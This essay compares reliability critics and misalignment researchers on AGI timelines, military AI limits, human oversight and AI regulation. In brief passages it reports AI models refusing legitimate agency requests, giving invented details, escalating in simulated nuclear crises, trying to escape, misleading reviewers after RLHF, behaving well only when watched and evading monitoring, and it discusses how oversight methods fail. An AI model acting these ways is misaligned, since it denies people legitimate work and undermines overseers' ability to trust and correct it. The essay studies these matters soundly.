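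The same researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded at a cost of about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent forgot where it had stored the right credentials and gave Apple's reviewers an invented phone number, and one of these errors required a person to step in. This resembles the mix of impressive work and odd lapses that the joint essay predicted. But a single run can't show how often such lapses happen, and the forecast doesn't come due until the end of 2029.

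The authors also expected that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. This already looked doubtful two months later. In January 2026 an engineer at the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. They ran uninterrupted for a week and wrote more than a million lines of code, although the browser could display only simple websites. In February, Carlini himself had Claude build a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) that could compile the Linux kernel, for about $20,000.

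The forecast was most wrong about new science. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, more than two years before the date in the forecast. Early 2029 was supposed to look basically like late 2025, which doesn't fit with a machine having helped to settle the best-known open problem in mathematics. It doesn't help the forecast much to object that the discovery wasn't independent, since Alpoge took part, or that mathematics isn't a science.

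A narrower version of the forecast, limited to research that no computer can check, may still hold. In summer 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to state their main research questions, then gave frontier agents the same questions, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. The agents also answered criticism by adding caveats, left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and ignored a strict length limit.

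Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on this question and describe how they tried to limit its influence. Developers have released stronger models since. Even so, the logs show agents failing at things a competent research student would manage, such as noticing that there was money left.

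### How the authors have changed their dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median forecasts of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for the arrival of strong AGI. By the time of the joint essay, their forecasts had moved later, to 2030, 2035 and 2033. All three could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though they wrote that they agreed "only barely".

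In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) again moved the forecasts earlier for an "automated coder", an AI so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to strong AGI, moved about a year and a half earlier.

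The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, almost exactly a year after the joint essay. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

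Kokotajlo no longer holds the shared view that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. In a debate later that month, he gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

The new dates warrant caution. The biggest single influence on the revision was a report by METR, which would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. On the other hand, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), AI experts and the public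 had all underestimated progress. The joint essay's forecast about new science erred in the same direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor have no comparable dates to revise. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that the normal-technology framework remains correct until there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. The framework is mainly about how slowly society absorbs new abilities, so it is hard to refute with news about models, even a startling result in mathematics. But in the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat an earlier admission that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

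### The measures they promised

The five authors ended their essay by promising to work together on metrics that would show early which of their two futures was coming. As of early December 2026, they did not appear to have published any. The AI Futures Project posted many forecasts over the following year, but none was a joint metric. Kapoor and Narayanan's series of real-world tests, which began with the iPhone app, had 17 collaborators at its launch, none of them from the *AI 2027* team. After the study of the rejected papers, they wrote that they would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in future.

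Each side has instead built a measure suited to its own theory. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with their AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%, and they now also track how much AI speeds up research as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor look for the part of research that AI can't do, because they expect that part to hold back the rest.

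Their reasoning relies on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole gets faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job gets done only about twice as fast. A commenter on the joint essay asked whether the world would still be normal if AI did 60–70% of research tasks while people supplied the creative ideas. By the same arithmetic, doing 70% of the work a hundred times faster would make research a little over three times as fast, and research would stay at that speed until AI learned to do the rest.

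The same arithmetic shows why METR's estimate alone can't settle the argument. AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast if it did about 42% of the work a hundred times faster and none of the rest. That could be an early stage of an explosion or close to a ceiling. The trend would be better evidence. One version of Lifland and colleagues' model uses a speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026, which corresponds to a share of about 17%. If both figures are right, the share more than doubled in six months, and the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor expect was not yet in effect.

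### Who agreed, and for how long

The essay's five signatories speak only for themselves. Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean, two of the five people credited with *AI 2027*, did not sign it, and neither did Russell, Bengio or Marcus. Marcus wants a boycott of generative AI, so he could hardly have endorsed the statement that its spread through the economy is generally good. The signatories were also unusually willing to talk to their opponents, so the essay shows how much agreement is possible between the two views rather than how much is typical.

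The agreement also covers only the years before strong AGI, and the two sides now disagree widely about how long that period will last. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, about a year away, while Narayanan and Kapoor are planning for it to last decades.

This difference affects what each side does, though neither has withdrawn its support for the six policy points, which do not include slowing AI development. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. The same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation that will study how institutions can adapt to AI and how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They complained that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief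 that superintelligence would overcome every social obstacle, and so focus on slowing the technology.

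## Why do both want AI kept from deciding alone in high-stakes settings?

A high-stakes setting is one where a single wrong action can cause death, large loss or irreversible damage. Both groups want people to make the decisions in these settings, as the joint essay's rule on critical systems shows, but for different reasons. Reliability critics point out that nobody can tell in advance which decision the system will get wrong. Misalignment researchers fear that a system with an unintended goal will pursue that goal with whatever power people give it. Either reason is enough to support the rule, but the difference matters when somebody proposes to relax it.

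### Ten failures a day, or 10,000 on one day

Suppose many copies of one AI model together make 10,000 decisions a day and get 1 in 1,000 wrong on average. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely, about 10 happen each day. But the average would be the same if the copies made no mistakes for 999 days and then got every decision wrong on the next day.

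| | Independent failures | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Worst day in 1,000 | Probably a little over 20 | 10,000 |
| Failures in the first 30 days | About 300 | None, with 97% probability |

Unreliability suggests scattered failures, because a slip by one copy of an AI has no obvious reason to coincide with a slip by another. A wrong goal suggests simultaneous failures, because every copy has the same goal and may get the chance to act on it at the same time. This distinction is only rough, since copies also share ordinary flaws, and an unusual input that reaches all of them at once can make them all fail. A wrong goal can also show up in just a few scattered runs, as with an agent that tries to escape 5% of the time.

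The two patterns of failure call for different evidence before anyone lifts a restriction. If failures are independent, a month's supervised trial would measure the error rate to within about 11%. The people responsible could then decide whether 10 failures a day are tolerable, as they might be for misrouted parcels but not for air strikes.

If all copies fail together, the same trial would probably show no failures. It would take about 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years, to be 95% confident that the copies fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 days. That calculation assumes a failure is equally likely on any day. If the copies misbehave only once people stop checking them, no supervised trial will reveal it, however long it runs.

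It may be easier to limit how bad the worst day is than to predict it. If 10,000 daily decisions were split evenly among ten separately built systems, and each system occasionally had a day when all its decisions failed, the worst day would usually have 1,000 failures. With a single system it would have 10,000, though bad days would be about a tenth as frequent. Splitting the decisions would help with both unreliability and misalignment, but only if the systems really were different. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may well share their flaws.

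### What Anthropic refused

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over a restriction of this kind. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

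Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. Amodei wrote that current frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops and needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He did not object to them in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

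Amodei's case against mass surveillance was mostly about what happens when the technology works. Powerful AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records, such as a person's movements and web browsing, into a full picture of their life. He called this incompatible with democratic values and said the law had not caught up. A more reliable model would make this problem worse. Anthropic also raised a concern about reliability, telling the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

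### The Pentagon's reply

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave his side on a podcast in March, as SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported. He, too, talked about reliability, but he meant the supplier's. He wanted a "reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle". He had asked Anthropic to imagine that the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that a human operator might not be able to make out the target, while an automatic counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

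According to Michael, Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and another for a drone swarm. He replied that exceptions wouldn't work because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic has disputed parts of his account.

The missile is a good counterexample to a rule that a person must approve every decision, because a person who is too slow also causes a failure. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's argument, because it doesn't show that a language model could do the job, and intercepting missiles in space is a much narrower task than picking out targets in a town. Michael also said that the military was working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, which is closer to Amodei's position than either side made it sound.

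The Pentagon also said it had no plans for the uses that Anthropic had refused. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Nolan (2026) noted in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that the dispute could also rest on what each side meant by "autonomous".

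Michael then used unpredictability as an argument against Anthropic. In a memo of 2 March he warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company could disable or alter this "black box" in the middle of an operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to support this. A model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

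The same facts expose a weakness in Anthropic's restrictions. They were purely contractual, so the company could neither see nor stop a forbidden use.

### How Marcus and the military experts responded

Marcus took Anthropic's side before the deadline. He wrote in *Code Red for Humanity?* (2026) that generative AI was "NOT remotely reliable enough" for life-or-death decisions and that using it in weapons without humans in the loop could be catastrophic. His new evidence was a study by Payne that put several models through simulated nuclear crises. According to the press report Marcus relied on, models chose a nuclear option in 95% of cases.

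That figure is alarming, but it is odd evidence of unreliability, because a model that escalates 95% of the time is behaving very predictably. The result fits better with a model that has learned the wrong priorities, or one that treats a simulation as a game because nobody dies in it. It gives both groups a reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, and that reason would remain even if models stopped hallucinating.

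Retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote that no large language model in its current form belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". Marcus reprinted the post in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. In comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shanahan was sceptical that AI would lead to human extinction, though he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

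The Pentagon's own Task Force Lima, set up to speed the adoption of generative AI, had also urged caution. It listed hallucinations, poor explainability, security holes and limited evaluation methods, and told leaders to use the technology only where it was well suited. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) cites this advice and concludes that both Anthropic's red lines and the Pentagon's heavy-handedness were "somewhat performative", given what the technology might do today.

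Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought Anthropic had drawn its line in the wrong place. The military already uses language models for decision support, where the model recommends a target and a person approves it. People tend to trust a machine's recommendation, so in her view this differs only superficially from letting the machine decide. She argued that if the models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are too unreliable for decision support. She added that war constantly produces situations unlike the models' training data, which they handle badly. Many copies of a model could meet the same unfamiliar situation at once, so this unreliability could also cause 10,000 failures in one day.

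Khlaaf's conclusion follows if the person approves nearly everything the AI recommends, but if the person catches most of its errors, a model that shouldn't make the decision can still be fit to advise. Her claim that generative AI is often only about 50% accurate doesn't settle this, since accuracy varies widely between tasks. But she is right that how well a rule against AI deciding alone works depends on the person who decides with it.

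Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, worried about the precedent and told Nolan that it would be very dangerous to coerce a company into allowing life-and-death uses of its technology when the company itself had called it unreliable for them. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI soon made its own deal with the Pentagon and announced three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The third comes close to the rule that reliability critics and misalignment researchers share. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* treats that remedy as hardly any enforcement at all. A company that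 can't see how the military uses its model may never learn of a breach.

### What has happened since

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

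The courts have disagreed. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that on 4 March, just after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close", and that agencies were still discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model. She thought neither fact was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

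On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses. It cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, but a model could still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

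Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that they argued a lawful process would have considered the specific risks of lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. Neither court has ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to fire a weapon.

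### A reason that expires

Anthropic is one of the companies most worried about misalignment, but in public it argued mainly as a reliability critic would. Amodei did not mention a weapon pursuing its own goal. In court, the company did state that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when the models act with little supervision.

Arguing from reliability was probably more persuasive, because a general can check whether a weapon hits the right target without accepting any theory about what AI systems want. But the argument no longer applies once the weapon is reliable enough. In September, Anthropic still said that AI was not reliable enough. If a later Claude mistook civilians for soldiers less often than trained troops do, Amodei's first objection would no longer hold. A misalignment researcher would have more to fear, however,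 because a weapon that rarely misses is more dangerous if it has the wrong goal.

Amodei's demand for oversight and guardrails might still apply if AI became reliable, but he doesn't specify in his statement what would satisfy it. Marcus has less reason to worry that his objection will become outdated, since he blames the design of language models and doesn't expect further work on the same design to fix the problem. Shanahan objects only to models "in their current form", so his objection might not apply to better ones.

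### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

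The agreement rests on what Bessent said. Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account was more general. Catherine Thorbecke reported in December, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that it said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase that doesn't mention weapons. A week after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

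Even as a spoken promise, it is ambiguous. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Michael's automatic missile defence would break the first version but might be allowed under the second. "Involved" is also vague, since a commander who switches on a weapon in the morning is involved in everything it does that day.

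The nuclear limit is older and narrower. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on misalignment, records that Xi and President Biden publicly agreed in November 2024 that AI should not be given control of nuclear weapons. A breach of this promise is easier to define than a "major" action, but the promise doesn't stop AI from advising the person who controls the weapons.

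### Utah's pilot and the conditions for lifting a restriction

Utah has begun to relax the rule for medicine in stages. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

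A reliability critic should like the principle of loosening supervision as evidence comes in, but 500 patients are not many. If the AI makes no serious mistake with the first 100, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 500 without one, the limit falls to 0.6%. A system that errs once in 1,000 prescriptions would have a 61% chance of getting through all 500 without a mistake. That much evidence is probably enough for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and a doctor could correct them, but it would not be enough for a drug that can kill.

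The same record would do little to reassure a misalignment researcher. A system that behaves well only under supervision would pass the first two stages, then might behave differently when the supervision changed. The weekly sample helps if the physician chooses it at random and the AI can't tell which cases will be in it. A misalignment researcher would probably still accept this pilot, because the short list only lets the AI choose between skin creams, which gives it almost no power to misuse, whatever its goal.

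The list would matter more as such schemes spread to stronger drugs or to systems that can also order tests and move money. A reliability critic would want a much longer record before dropping the restrictions there, one that included rare and unfamiliar cases and measured how bad the errors were. A misalignment researcher would also want evidence that the system behaves the same way when it believes nobody is checking, and when it has more power than it had in the trial. The *AI 2027* team might one day hand over some responsibilities after "rigorous evidence", but it has to explain how anyone could get the evidence a misalignment researcher wants without handing over the power first.

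AI is harder to test for weapons than for medicine, because a military can't observe a system across many real nuclear crises the way a hospital can observe one with its first 100 patients. The military would have to rely on exercises and simulations. These can show that a weapon often picks the wrong target, but a system that can recognise an exercise may behave differently in a war.

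## What oversight of AI systems and AI companies do both support?

Both groups support human oversight, meaning that a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Both also want outsiders to check the companies that build AI. But requiring a person to make the final decision achieves little if that person approves whatever the AI recommends, and experiments suggest that people often do.

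### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets fairly detailed rules for human oversight of "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and halt them in a safe state. Suppliers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive that check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

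Companies do not have to comply with these duties yet. The duties would have started on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, gives August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

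Both groups can support everything on this list, though they would test it differently. For example, a reliability critic wants a stop button for when an agent starts deleting the wrong files, while a misalignment researcher also asks whether the agent could interfere with the button. In both cases, the button only helps if someone notices that something is wrong.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

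In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer that told them when something needed attention. It was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges were never wrong. When the computer failed to report an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, users followed it about two thirds of the time.

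Experts make the same mistake as students. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
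|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, so the last row is uncertain. The table also compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how many mammograms the radiologists would have graded correctly without advice.

The EU rule relies on people being aware of the problem, and a small trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness isn't enough. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who received correct advice on every case scored 84.9% on average, and those who received wrong advice on three of the six scored 73.3%. If the correct advice helped both groups equally, scores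 on those three cases were about 23 percentage points lower with the wrong advice.

Review is a weaker safeguard when errors look right. If an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors misses 5. If the errors look right and the reviewer catches only 20%, the reviewer misses 40.

A more accurate system doesn't necessarily solve this. If a new version makes only 20 errors but they all look right, a reviewer who catches 20% of them misses 16, over three times as many as the alert reviewer missed with the worse system. For only 5 to get through, the new system would have to make no more than about 6 errors in 1,000. More accurate systems may also make reviewers less alert, because people stop looking for errors they rarely find.

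Some training methods make errors harder to spot. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers for seeming right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models this way, without deliberately training them to mislead, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming.

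Reliability critics can cite this result as evidence that the models have become tools whose faults are harder to see, while misalignment researchers can cite it as another example of the problem in the boat race, because the training rewarded approval when the developers wanted correct answers.

### Can a human reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. Green argues that the policies then legitimise bad systems, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who checks it, and can blame that employee when the algorithm fails.

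Suppose clerks working without AI would make 30 errors in 1,000 cases. Their agency buys an AI system that makes 50 errors in the same number of cases, and the clerks who check its output catch 20% of them, leaving 40. The review looks useful because it catches ten errors, but the service now makes ten more than it did without AI. If the agency would not have bought the system without the promise of review, that promise led to the additional errors.

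Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. An agency can collect that evidence fairly easily for ordinary errors by planting known mistakes among the outputs and counting how many its reviewers catch. This is harder for kinds of errors that nobody has thought to plant.

Green's criticism is especially awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work, so their position depends heavily on people being good at it. But they don't rely only on reviewers. They mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a sharp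 price move, even if every human overseer trusts the trading software.

### How to supervise work that people can't check

Misalignment researchers expect ordinary review to work less well as AI improves. A person can't read a million lines of code, or easily judge a plan in a field where the AI is more capable. They also think that a system with a goal of its own would have a reason to find out which errors get past its reviewer. The 20% catch rate in the example would then fall as the system became more capable.

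Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks a winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read and quote from a story, while the judges answered questions about it without reading it. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. But these judges could have checked the answers themselves if they had been given the story, whereas people won't be able to check a superhuman system's work even with full access to it.

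In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one model had to catch or judge another, and rated the models as chess players are rated. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 10 points out of 11. When the overseer was rated 400 points below the model it oversaw, it succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% in the other three games. Games are a rough stand-in for real supervision, but the result suggests that the choice of method matters greatly and that no method tested so far would be enough on its own.

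Reliability critics could use the same tools, since companies already produce more AI-written code than people can review. They would probably object that one unreliable model would be checking another. If an AI checker catches half of the 40 errors that the human reviewer missed, 20 remain, but nearly all 40 may remain if the checker has the same blind spots as the model that made them. Misalignment researchers also worry that two copies of a system with the same unintended goal might cover for each other.

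### What Marcus and Russell asked the Senate for in 2023

If a reviewer can't be sure of catching a system's errors, the company that built it must take responsibility for more of them. In 2023, Marcus and Russell each advised a US Senate subcommittee on how to supervise AI companies. Marcus testified on 16 May, alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Russell on 25 July, alongside Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

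| Measure | Marcus, May 2023 | Russell, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | A safety review like the one for new drugs | Proof from the provider that the system meets safety criteria; licences for providers and a register of systems |
| After release | Monitoring, with power to recall flawed systems | Immediate withdrawal of systems that break set rules, possibly with fines |
| New federal agency | Yes | Yes, with power to write rules |
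| Outsiders' access | Independent scientists review systems before release | Researchers get access to systems and data |
| International body | A neutral research body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory | A coordinating body, and possibly a research organisation like CERN |

Marcus argued for review before release because, if a company introduces something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it" (Fox News, *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*). GeekWire reported that a year later Marcus still wanted risky new forms of AI to go through an approval process like the drug regulator's.

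A reliability critic could use much of Russell's argument. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) described how an average player used an unusual but legal style to beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. He also cited ChatGPT's invented court cases and its false accusations against a law professor and an Australian mayor.

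Russell wanted regulators to withdraw any system that copied itself, broke into other computers, gave guidance on biological or chemical weapons, or defamed real people. The first two rules address loss of control. The last is about reliability, and it is so strict that, applied literally, it could have taken ChatGPT off the market that summer. Russell admitted that a system could obey every rule and still be dangerous, because nobody knew how to write a criterion that would ban only the systems that threaten human existence. But the rules would at least push developers to make AI "predictable and controllable", a goal that covers both groups' concerns.

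Out of fear of losing control of AI, Russell proposed that providers be required to build in a proven way to shut down a system and every copy it had made, and to use it if, for example, the system started replicating. A similar proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, reached Congress in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lieu said it would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their systems, to report incidents and to keep forensic records. The announcement covers both systems that malfunction and systems that escape human control, so the bill doesn't depend on which group is right.

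Russell argued that licensing need not be a burden, noting that an American restaurant needs about ten permits and that some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. But health inspectors have a standard for judging whether a kitchen is clean, and Russell's testimony acknowledged that no regulator had an equivalent standard for AI.

### What became law

The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from its rules for high-risk uses, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's *Article 113* delayed the power to fine these developers until August 2026.

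California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York passed the RAISE Act the same year. Both laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California's law does not require an independent audit.

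The state laws fit misalignment researchers' concerns better than reliability critics'. They apply to frontier developers, and FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a catastrophic risk must involve death, serious injury or property damage from a single incident. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A faulty medical model that harmed one patient in each of 1,000 hospitals would not meet this definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident. FPF says reportable incidents under the state laws generally require actual harm, but can also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. An agent that wiped a company's database without hurting anyone would probably not be reportable.

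Reliability critics therefore have more to gain from the EU's rules on high-risk uses, which now start in December 2027. They would also gain from reports of near misses, which have helped make aviation safer. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that FPF compared with the state laws, dropped the requirement of actual harm, which would help near misses get reported. But it also left out deception, the warning sign misalignment researchers most want to hear about.

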